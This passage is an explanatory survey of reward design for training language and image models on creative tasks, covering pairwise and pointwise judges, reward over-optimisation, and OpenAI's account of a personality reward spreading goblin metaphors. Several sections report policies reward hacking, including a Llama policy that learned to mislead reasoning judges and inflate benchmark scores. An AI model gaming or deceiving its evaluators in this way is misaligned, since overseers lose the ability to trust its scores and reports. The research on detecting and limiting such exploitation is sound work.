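Writing-Zero, from Jia and colleagues, needs far fewer comparisons because it picks one output in each group at random and compares the others with it. Its judge is a language model that reads two pieces of writing and writes principles for assessing that pair. The principles for two wedding toasts could be quite different from those for two horror stories. The judge then writes a critique and scores each piece from 0 to 10, and the piece with the higher score wins.

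The researchers trained this judge on about 10,000 pairs of writing samples that people had compared. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write example critiques, and kept those for 500 pairs on which it chose the human favorite regardless of which sample came first. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for picking the human favorite, with a smaller reward if its scores were less than two points apart.

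The writer is trained with bootstrapped relative policy optimisation (BRPO). The judge compares each output with the randomly chosen reference, and the output gets +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. BRPO uses these scores directly as advantages, without dividing by a standard deviation. The references come from the writer's own outputs, so they improve as the writer does, without any human examples.

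With an unusually good or bad reference, nearly every output would get the same reward. BRPO therefore discards a group if the average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6. In a group of 16 that the judge ranks without ties, this rules out around 40% of the possible references. The remaining rewards are still coarse, because a brilliant story gets the same +1 as one that barely beats the reference.

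Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with ordinary GRPO using a pointwise judge. They ran the comparison on a base model and on a model they had already fine-tuned for writing. They tested the trained models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on an in-house test that uses a separate judge, which they trained on people's preferences for the same set of prompts.

| Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
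|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, pointwise scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model, comparisons (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model, no further training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, pointwise scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model, comparisons | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two rewards rank differently on the two tests. The model trained from the base model with the pointwise reward sometimes produced gibberish, yet it got the highest WritingBench score in the table, which the researchers reasonably treat as inflated. Its responses were also 45% longer than Writing-Zero's and contained about seven times as much unnecessary explanation, such as praise for how well they met the request.

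People judged only the fine-tuned models. On 166 prompts, they preferred the comparison-trained model 28 times and the pointwise one 18 times, and rated the two equal on the other 120. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The evidence that comparisons prevented a collapse from the base model is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved a model that already wrote well.

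The pairwise judge agreed with people on 57.5% of existing creative writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the pointwise judge, which had far more training data. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may be a poor guide to how well it holds up when a model is trained against it. But the experiment changed both the type of judge and the training algorithm, so it's unclear which change helped.

### When a tie counts as a loss

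Jia and colleagues say that BRPO's advantages average zero without further adjustment. This is true if every comparison has a winner and the order of the two outputs doesn't matter. For example, if a ghost story beats a comedy, the ghost story gets +1 when the comedy is the reference, and the comedy gets −1 when the ghost story is the reference. Each is equally likely to be the reference, so the +1 and −1 cancel on average.

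Ties break this symmetry because the rule gives −1 for anything other than a win. If two stories tie, each gets −1 when the other is the reference. If a share t of comparisons are ties, the average reward is −t, so a 20% tie rate makes it −0.2.

Exact ties may be rare with one vote because the judge can give fractional scores. They become more common when the judge votes several times, since an output must then win every vote to earn +1. If two stories are equally good and the judge guesses, each has a one in four chance of winning both of two votes, so its average reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

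Counting ties as losses lowers rewards overall and also changes which outputs do best. The second effect matters more, because a shift that is the same for every output makes updates noisier without changing their average direction. Suppose one story ties with every reference, while another wins 10% of the time and loses 90%. The first averages −1 and the second −0.8, so training favors a story that usually loses over one that never loses. If a tie earned zero, the first story would come out ahead. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should earn zero.

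### A different opponent for each output

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare each output with its own random opponent from the group. Their judge first writes criteria for the prompt, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. A win earns +2 and a loss −2, and the usual group formula then turns the totals into advantages.

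This takes only one comparison per output, but the reward depends heavily on the random choice of opponent. In a group of six, the second-best story has a one-in-five chance of being compared with the best one, and then gets the same −2 as the worst story. This noise should average out over many groups, but learning will be slower.

UniCreative also subtracts 5 if the model plans a short piece or fails to plan a long one, and up to 5 for an unsuitable length. These penalties outweigh the judge's verdict. A poem that wins its comparison after some planning gets 2 − 5 = −3, while an unplanned poem that loses gets −2.

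After training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's WritingBench score rose from 77.1 to 82.4, and the share of its short greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. It also chose correctly between planning and writing directly 91.4% of the time, up from 74.5%. The reward penalised the wrong choice on every prompt, so the model was trained to choose correctly, although Wei and colleagues call this an emergent "meta-cognitive" ability.

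The paper argues that comparisons are more reliable than scores for creative writing. The main experiments don't test this, because they don't include a comparison with the same model trained on pointwise scores.

### Judging each pair in both orders

In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (May 2026) drop comparisons whose result depends on the order of the outputs. They split each group into separate pairs and show the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, so a group of eight needs only eight judgments. An output wins only if the judge prefers it both times. If the two verdicts conflict, the method counts a tie and leaves both outputs out of the update.

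This removes verdicts based purely on position, but it doesn't remove all random ones, because a judge that guesses each time will agree with itself on half of the pairs.

A losing output gets a reward of −c, where c is a constant. A winning output gets c times the length of the shortest winner in the group, divided by its own length. If c is 1 and a 1,000-word comedy and a 2,000-word ghost story both win, the comedy gets 1 and the ghost story gets 0.5. This discourages padding in conversation, but in fiction it would also penalise a story that needs the length.

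To preserve variety, the method adds a diversity bonus to the reward. It turns each output into an embedding and measures its distance from the average embedding of a small subgroup. The nearest output gets a bonus of 0 and the furthest gets 1, but if all the distances are nearly the same, every output gets 0. The group formula then normalises the combined reward over the outputs that remain.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-playing, where a model answers as a given character. The results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separate the effects of comparisons and the diversity term:

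| Training | Staying in character | General answer quality | Clusters of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Comparisons only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Comparisons and diversity term | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |

Training on comparisons alone improved both measures of quality over GRPO but produced slightly less variety. This fits the earlier argument that variety is a property of a set of outputs. Changing how a judge ranks individual answers doesn't reward the policy for producing several kinds of answer. Adding the diversity term recovered some variety but lowered general answer quality, and the original model's outputs were still the most varied.

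The researchers also tried the diversity term with pointwise scores instead of comparisons. The number of clusters jumped to 7.67, but the score for staying in character fell to 4.22. They conclude that comparisons keep the diversity term under control. But the term may have been too large relative to the pointwise scores, in which case a smaller weight might have worked.

### Breeding sculptures with local choices

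Pairwise choices can also guide a creative process without training the generator. Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution & Foundation*, used Google's Gemini to breed abstract 3D forms on a computer. Artists have made such evolutionary art since the 1980s by picking their favorite forms in each generation. Automating the choice usually meant writing a formula for beauty, which researchers had tried for decades with limited success.

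The system starts with 16 forms and pairs them at random. For each pair, Gemini picks the one that looks more like a target, such as a chicken, or shows more promise of becoming one. The system keeps the eight winners and adds a mutated copy of each, which makes 16 forms for the next generation. A run of 200 generations takes 1,600 comparisons, about three hours and $24. Nobody has to define a score for all possible forms, because Gemini compares only two at a time.

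The researchers chose pairs after larger groups failed. When they gave Gemini more than two images at once, its choices were biased toward certain positions, and with 12 it seemed to skip some of the later ones. Scores were also unreliable in a side experiment that used a scale of 0 to 1,000 on sets of 25 images. One request could produce scores of up to 500, while an identical request produced nearly all zeros and none above 9. The ranking may have been more stable than the scores, since breeding from the highest scorers, with an artist's help, still produced some impressive forms.

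Local choices led to recognisable chickens and fly heads, but runs could get stuck. When the target was a diatom, a microscopic alga with a glassy shell, Gemini often kept choosing spiky forms like sea urchins. These had the right symmetry and won their immediate contests, but they crowded out forms that might have developed the right texture. To restore variety, the system decided two of the eight contests by visual complexity every 20 generations, but runs still got stuck.

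The study doesn't compare this approach with a score-based version of the same system. Looking like a chicken is also a much narrower goal than being beautiful. The results show that local choices can work for a stated target, but not how well they would work if based on taste alone.

### Knowing who won but not whether it was good

A win rate doesn't measure absolute quality. If all four stories are terrible, the least terrible one wins every comparison and gets the same advantage as the best of four excellent ones. When every comparison has a winner, the average win rate is also 0.5 throughout training. Yang and colleagues say developers therefore can't use the tournament reward to tell when training has converged, and they rely on separate tests instead.

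Pointwise scores don't fully avoid this problem, because the group formula cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt. But developers can keep the original scores. If a judge's scale is reasonably stable, they can use them to plot the average score, discard prompts where every story is bad, or apply the quality gates that some diversity methods need, none of which is possible with win rates alone.

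The two kinds of reward can also be combined. Wang and colleagues added a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to their win rates. The UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02, while all three independent measures of image quality fell slightly.

### Comparing to train the judge, scoring to train the policy

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation and editing, argues for using comparisons only while training the judge. The finished judge then scores each output separately during the generator's training.

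Their first reason is inconsistency. Three existing models that compared images gave contradictory judgments on 25.5% to 54.7% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the images. The second is that pointwise scoring takes less computation, so developers can use larger groups. Comparing each output with only a few others takes less computation than comparing every pair, but then an output's reward depends on which others it is compared with, as with UniCreative's second-best story.

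A Bradley-Terry reward, the obvious choice for training such a judge, grows with the gap between the preferred image's score and the other's. Bai and colleagues found that it pushed scores toward the two ends of the scale, because widening the gap always increased the reward, even after the judge scored the preferred image higher.

Their alternative has the judge evaluate each image in a pair eight times, without seeing the other one. Let μ⁺ be the average score of the image people preferred and μ⁻ the average score of the other. An evaluation of the preferred image that gives it a score s earns

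1 if s − μ⁻ > m, and 0 otherwise

where m is a required margin. An evaluation of the other image earns 1 if μ⁺ − s > m. Suppose the preferred image averages 7 and the other 6, on a scale where m is 0.5. A score of 7 for the preferred image earns the full reward, and so would a 10, so the judge gains nothing by exaggerating.

About 4,000 pairs were enough to raise the judge's agreement with human preferences from 65.8% to 67.9% on one image-generation benchmark and from 53.0% to 58.2% on an editing benchmark. Using the judge's scores as the reward improved all three image generators the researchers trained. For example, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement.

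Their training settings also suggest a simpler remedy for the illusory advantage. For several generators, they divided by a global standard deviation instead of each group's own. If a batch contained only the two groups from the start of this section, the standard deviation of all eight scores would be about 1. The scores 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99 would give advantages of about ±0.01 and 0, while 5, 3, 3 and 1 would give ±2 and 0. Wang and colleagues correctly object that smaller updates only slow the exploitation of a biased judge, but win rates don't remove the bias either.

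*POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, argues that a judge trained on comparisons reduces quality to a single number and becomes outdated as the policy's writing changes. It instead uses human-written reference stories and a language model that scores stories against a detailed rubric. The concern about outdated judges applies to any fixed judge trained on old pairs, including one that gives pointwise scores, such as Bai and colleagues'.

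Bai and colleagues didn't train a generator on pairwise rewards as a baseline, so their argument relies on cost and consistency. The experiments that tested both kinds of reward mostly favored pairwise rewards, but they involved images, research reports and other open-ended tasks, and they offer little direct evidence about fiction. A fair test for stories would use the same judge and the same number of judgments for both methods, and have people rate the results.

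Pointwise judges also produce more ties. Bai and colleagues' judge gave both images the same score on 12.2% of pairs in one benchmark and 20.7% in another. They left ties out of their main accuracy figures, and counting each tie as half right lowers the 67.9% to 63.9%. Ties can be useful in training, however. When several stories are equally good, equal scores favor none of them, whereas a judge that must pick a winner would favor one even though it is no better.

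## What happens when a learned judge is optimised for many steps

A judge that picks the better of two stories most of the time can still be a poor target for training. Training makes high-scoring stories more common, and a story can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Over many steps, the model can produce more and more overrated stories, so the reward keeps rising while the writing gets worse. This is over-optimisation, and researchers call exploiting a judge's errors reward hacking. The image generators that drifted toward dark or over-saturated pictures under pointwise scores were an example.

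### How selection finds a judge's errors

Suppose a judge's score for a story is the story's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A story that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. More generally, the share of an above-average score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

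where Var is the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this effect alone can't make quality fall. Higher-scoring stories would still be better on average, just by less than their scores suggest.

Quality falls when the relationship between score and quality changes as training changes the policy. The judge learned from an earlier policy's outputs. If the longer stories among them were usually better, the judge may have learned to reward length itself. The trained policy can then write stories longer than any of those, and their scores keep rising even if the extra words add nothing. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from failures of this kind, outside the range of the judge's training data.

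The process is also self-reinforcing. Once a policy produces a kind of story that the judge overrates, that story gets a positive advantage and becomes more common. Later groups contain more variations on it, and training favors whichever variation the judge overrates most.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Measuring the decline requires an independent check of quality at many points in training, which would be expensive with human annotators. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the annotators with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This reference judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained much smaller judges on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller judges' scores. Because the reference judge had defined which answers were better, its scores could also show whether quality had really risen.

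For reinforcement learning, the reference judge's score followed the curve

R(d) = d · ( α − β · log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and R is the improvement over the original. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · d.

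In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, a KL divergence of 20. At d = 12.2 the gain is gone, and any further training makes the policy worse than the one it started from. If β were 0.3, the score would peak at 3.1 when d = 10.3. In the experiments, larger judges had a lower β and nearly the same α, so their scores peaked higher and later.

The same pattern appears without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

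How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how many comparisons the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the improvement in true quality can't exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here K is the KL divergence allowed in training, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among outputs, and p is the share of all possible outputs that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons don't contain enough information to find anything better. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that limit is a KL divergence of about 6.4. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 8.7 but increase the largest possible improvement by only 17%.

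A formula of the same form fitted the experimental results very closely. But the experiments used best-of-n selection, which generates n samples and keeps the one the judge scores highest, and a related reweighting method, so they don't show what happens in a long reinforcement learning run.

Gao and colleagues' design can't measure the reference judge's own errors about what people want. They also assumed that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curve might not hold once models could do so.

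### Story writers trained on pairwise verdicts

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, applies the reference-judge design to fiction. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench. This model, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, became the reference judge. It labeled about 21,800 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

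Each size of judge came in two versions. The direct version gives only a verdict and was trained to imitate the reference judge. The reasoning version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

The story writers were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a writer produced two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. The program dropped pairs with contradictory verdicts and used DPO to make the preferred story in each remaining pair more likely. Every ten steps, it saved a snapshot of the writer's work for the reference judge to compare with other snapshots.

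The researchers converted the reference judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a version of the Bradley-Terry scale used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training with them usually produced worse writers. The table compares the highest-rated snapshots from matched runs, and a positive number means training with the direct judge produced the better writer.

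| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Direct judge's lead in Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
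| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judges won in seven of the eight settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven wins. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, so repeating the training from scratch could change the results by more than the intervals show.

One run shows over-optimisation especially clearly. A 4-billion-parameter writer trained by a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at 803 Elo under the reference judge around step 320, then fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same period, its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. A drop of 302 points means the reference judge would prefer the earlier version about 85% of the time. Ratings vary between snapshots, and another run in the same comparison gained 128 points in ten steps, but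 this decline is much larger.

Across the eight settings, writers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with direct judges. A developer who watched only the training judge's scores would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. When the writer and the direct judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot shared the same opening line. The reference judge evaluates one pair at a time, so it can't detect that nearly all the stories start the same way.

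### Why the more accurate judge can train worse

Two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and some mistakes matter more in training. Confusing two rare kinds of story does little harm, but slightly overrating an opening line that the policy can put on any story affects every update. A test on fixed pairs of human-written stories may not include that line.

The same study found a similar gap within a single judge's training. A reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better writer.

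*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives another reason why accuracy isn't enough. It proves that when a judge gives almost equal scores to everything the initial policy writes, both the reward and the true quality rise slowly, even if the judge ranks every output correctly. A less accurate judge whose scores are more spread out can therefore teach faster. This is unlikely to explain the October result, because those judges picked winners instead of giving scores.

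The October study can't show that reasoning itself was the problem, since the two versions of each judge also had different training. The reference judge, which supplied the labels for all the others, may also have favored one side because it was a direct judge from the same model family.

The researchers checked this with a second judge, a larger Qwen3 model, which compared the best stories from direct and reasoning runs in two of the settings. It preferred the stories from the direct runs in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show which were better. The leads in the table would predict about 60. The second judge therefore didn't find as large a difference as the reference judge did, and no people rated the stories.

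### When the reference judge is misled too

A reference judge can reveal over-optimisation only if it doesn't share the errors the policy has learned to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) reported a case where this condition failed.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. They then used the smaller judges to train three policies on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

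Hacking was obvious with judges that gave a score directly. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell sharply. Larger training judges raised the peak in reference scores and delayed the decline, but none prevented it.

Judges that reasoned first only seemed to solve the problem. The reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, but one of the policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing better work. The researchers found that it did this consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't fix it.

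The Llama policy's outputs also received an inflated score on a public benchmark. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and comparisons instead of scores, so the policy's outputs exploited weaknesses that several judges share. The other two policies scored lower, which suggests that the result depends on the starting model.

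Pairwise judging did not prevent this. Liu and colleagues also rewarded each output by the share of other outputs in its group that it beat, as several methods for creative training do. The policy showed ordinary reward hacking with a direct judge, but with a reasoning judge it again learned to mislead and scored 90.8% on the creative-writing benchmark. Training took about six times as long as with pointwise scores.

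Policies trained with reasoning judges got higher reference scores in the March study but usually lower ones in the October study. The difference may come from how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues first trained their successful judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When they skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as the October study did, the policies' reference scores fell again.

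In both studies, the judges that did best were those that worked most like the reference judge. In the March study they copied its reasoning, and in the October study they gave direct verdicts, as it did. A high reference score may therefore partly reflect a judge's similarity to the reference judge.

A falling reference score is good evidence of over-optimisation, but a rising one is much weaker evidence against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trains a story writer on LitBench's reward model and treats a decline on a separate creative-writing benchmark as the sign of reward hacking. This check is sensible but could miss a policy that also misleads the benchmark's judge.

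### What a rubric leaves out

Another way to make a judge harder to exploit is to have it apply a rubric. This reward can fail if the judge checks the criteria badly or the rubric omits something important. In a Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes on medical and science questions.

Researchers trained the same policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge were unanimously rejected by three frontier models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Typical errors included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement and giving credit for a claim that the answer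 never made.

Better checking helped, but it didn't fix the rubric. When the three frontier models used the rubric to compare answers to the medical questions, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

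The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. About 90.2% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% covered errors or things to avoid, so a policy could keep raising its score by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once.

Their tasks weren't creative, but the problem could easily be worse for fiction. If a rubric asks for a twist, sensory detail and convincing dialogue, a story could have all three and still be tedious, and a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give it full marks. Written criteria missed at least a quarter of the predictable preference among Reddit stories, so a rubric for stories has large gaps even before optimisation begins.

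Human examples can help find what a judge misses. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested judges on sections of academic papers. Direct pairwise judges preferred AI text to expert human writing 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, and standard AI-written rubrics didn't detect the experts' advantage either. After the researchers adjusted the rubrics to favor a set of expert-written sections, the judge ranked the human writing higher on new papers too. This method depends on human work that is reliably better, and it could teach a judge to reward signs of human authorship.

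Developers can also revise the reward during training. In a writing case from *EvoRS* (2026), many outputs contained word-count tags, placeholders or leftover pieces of templates, and some of them still earned high rewards. An AI agent that inspected the outputs added a penalty for these flaws, and later updates extended it to new ones. The agent also added criteria for missing qualities, which matters because penalties cover only the flaws that someone has noticed.

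### Larger judges and earlier stopping

Slower training also delays reward hacking, so any comparison of defences has to account for training speed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks both the training reward and the gap between the training judge and a stronger one. If a defence lowers both, it may only have slowed training.

Larger judges do best on this test. In the October study, a 4-billion-parameter writer reached best ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719 Elo with direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. (These ratings come from a different set of comparisons than the rating of the run that fell to 501.) The benefit continued even when the judge was larger than the writer. It was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly beat the 14-billion-parameter one.

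A larger writer may need a larger judge. With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the two smallest writers peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer around step 130. Gao and colleagues' results don't support the need for a larger judge, though they compared only two policy sizes. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger policy moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps.

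Stopping early takes fewer resources than building a larger judge, but it is hard to know when to stop because the training judge's reward usually keeps rising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the reward peaked at or near the end, long after the reference panel's scores had levelled off or begun to fall.

One proposed signal needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program then compares how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. When the two probabilities stop getting closer, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score.

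However, the signal can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

*EvalStop* (2026) instead stops a run when its scores on separate tests decline. In simulated training runs, 98% of its alarms were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. It hasn't yet been tested on real runs, and it would miss any problem that the separate tests miss. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in a judge so they can identify when the policy starts to exploit it. This setup could be used to test detectors like EvalStop.

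### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

The KL penalty should help in principle, because it keeps the policy close to outputs like those the judge learned from. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked only like early stopping. A policy with the penalty stopped moving away from the original model sooner, but at any given distance from that model, its outputs were no better than without the penalty.

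Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest direct judge, and the policies exploited the judge at all four. In the October study, the reference judge rated the writing produced with the weakest of five penalties highest. Before the final snapshot at step 260, the highest rating was 1,122 Elo with a penalty of 0.002 and 357 with a penalty of 0.1. The strong penalty mostly prevented learning during that period. It might have compared better in a longer run, since over-optimisation takes time to appear.

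Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well the penalty works depends on how common the judge's very large errors are. If they are rare enough, loosening the penalty keeps improving the outputs. If they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy can get an enormous reward without being any more useful than the original model.

This happens because the KL penalty stays small even when a policy makes a rare output much more common. Suppose one output in a million is nonsense that the judge overrates by 10,000 points. A policy that produces this nonsense 1% of the time, and otherwise leaves its outputs unchanged, gains 100 points of average reward while its KL divergence rises by only about 0.08.

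Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found no sign of heavy tails. A judge with a fixed scale can't have them. Liu and colleagues' policies still exploited judges that scored from 0 to 9, so avoiding extreme scores isn't enough to prevent exploitation. The penalty can still help preserve variety.

### Fresh judgments and human readers

Another obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest work and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new judge for each, should add

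β · d · log k

to the final quality. In the earlier example, the policy had lost its entire gain by d = 12.2. Four rounds would leave it 6.8 points ahead instead. The estimate assumes that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it must fail if the rounds become too short.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with small models and general instructions. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. With a single round, quality fell below its starting level once the policy had moved far enough, but with four rounds it stayed above that level even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

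Training each new judge on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was safer than continuing from the last version, because over-optimised policies rarely recovered fully. A developer who notices over-optimisation late may therefore have to discard the policy and keep only the comparisons.

Collecting new comparisons during training may also use annotators' time more efficiently. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the judge and the policy continuously as choices arrived, and used the judge's uncertainty to select informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000 collected in advance. Because the method combined techniques, it is hard to say how much of the saving came from using new comparisons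 alone.

Wolf and colleagues simulated their annotators with a larger reward model, so their result shows that fresh labels can bring one judge closer to another. Human labels would have an advantage for fiction, because readers don't share all of a model's blind spots. But human labels would be slow and expensive to collect for long stories, and readers who compare only one pair at a time could still miss a repeated opening line.

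Even a small human check can catch problems that automatic tests miss. In the March study, the reference judge and the public benchmark both rated the misleading outputs highly, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs.

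## How a rewarded style spreads through a deployed model

Reading outputs also exposed a style reward that affected far more than its designers intended. In 2025 and 2026, successive OpenAI models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often, though a single mention did no harm. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for one optional personality.

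### Where the goblins were

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in use and still be rare, and the company wasn't especially alarmed.

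Users and staff noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where the mentions of "goblin" were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of them, "Nerdy", added standing instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who doesn't take serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other.

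Personality instructions partly explain the goblin metaphors, since a model told to be playful will use sillier metaphors. But mentions of goblins also seemed to increase with each release, so OpenAI suspected that the training that teaches models to follow these instructions was contributing.

### What the reward favored

The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

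Comparing outputs for the same task was the right check, since only differences within a prompt affect group-based training. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how big the advantage was.

The audit also can't show whether the judge rewarded the goblins themselves or other playful features of the answers that contained them. Rescoring the answers after replacing each goblin with an equally playful image, such as a scheming cat, would separate these two explanations.

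### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. It found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. In an invented example, if mentions of goblins rose from 4% to 8% of Nerdy outputs, they might rise from 0.05% to 0.1% of the others.

We would expect an equal proportional rise if training changed something that both conditions share. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in any context. The Nerdy reward never evaluated ordinary answers, so it did not penalize mentions of goblins in them.

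OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most natural explanation, but another reward that favored whimsical language everywhere could also have caused the parallel rise. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is correct.

### From outputs back to training data

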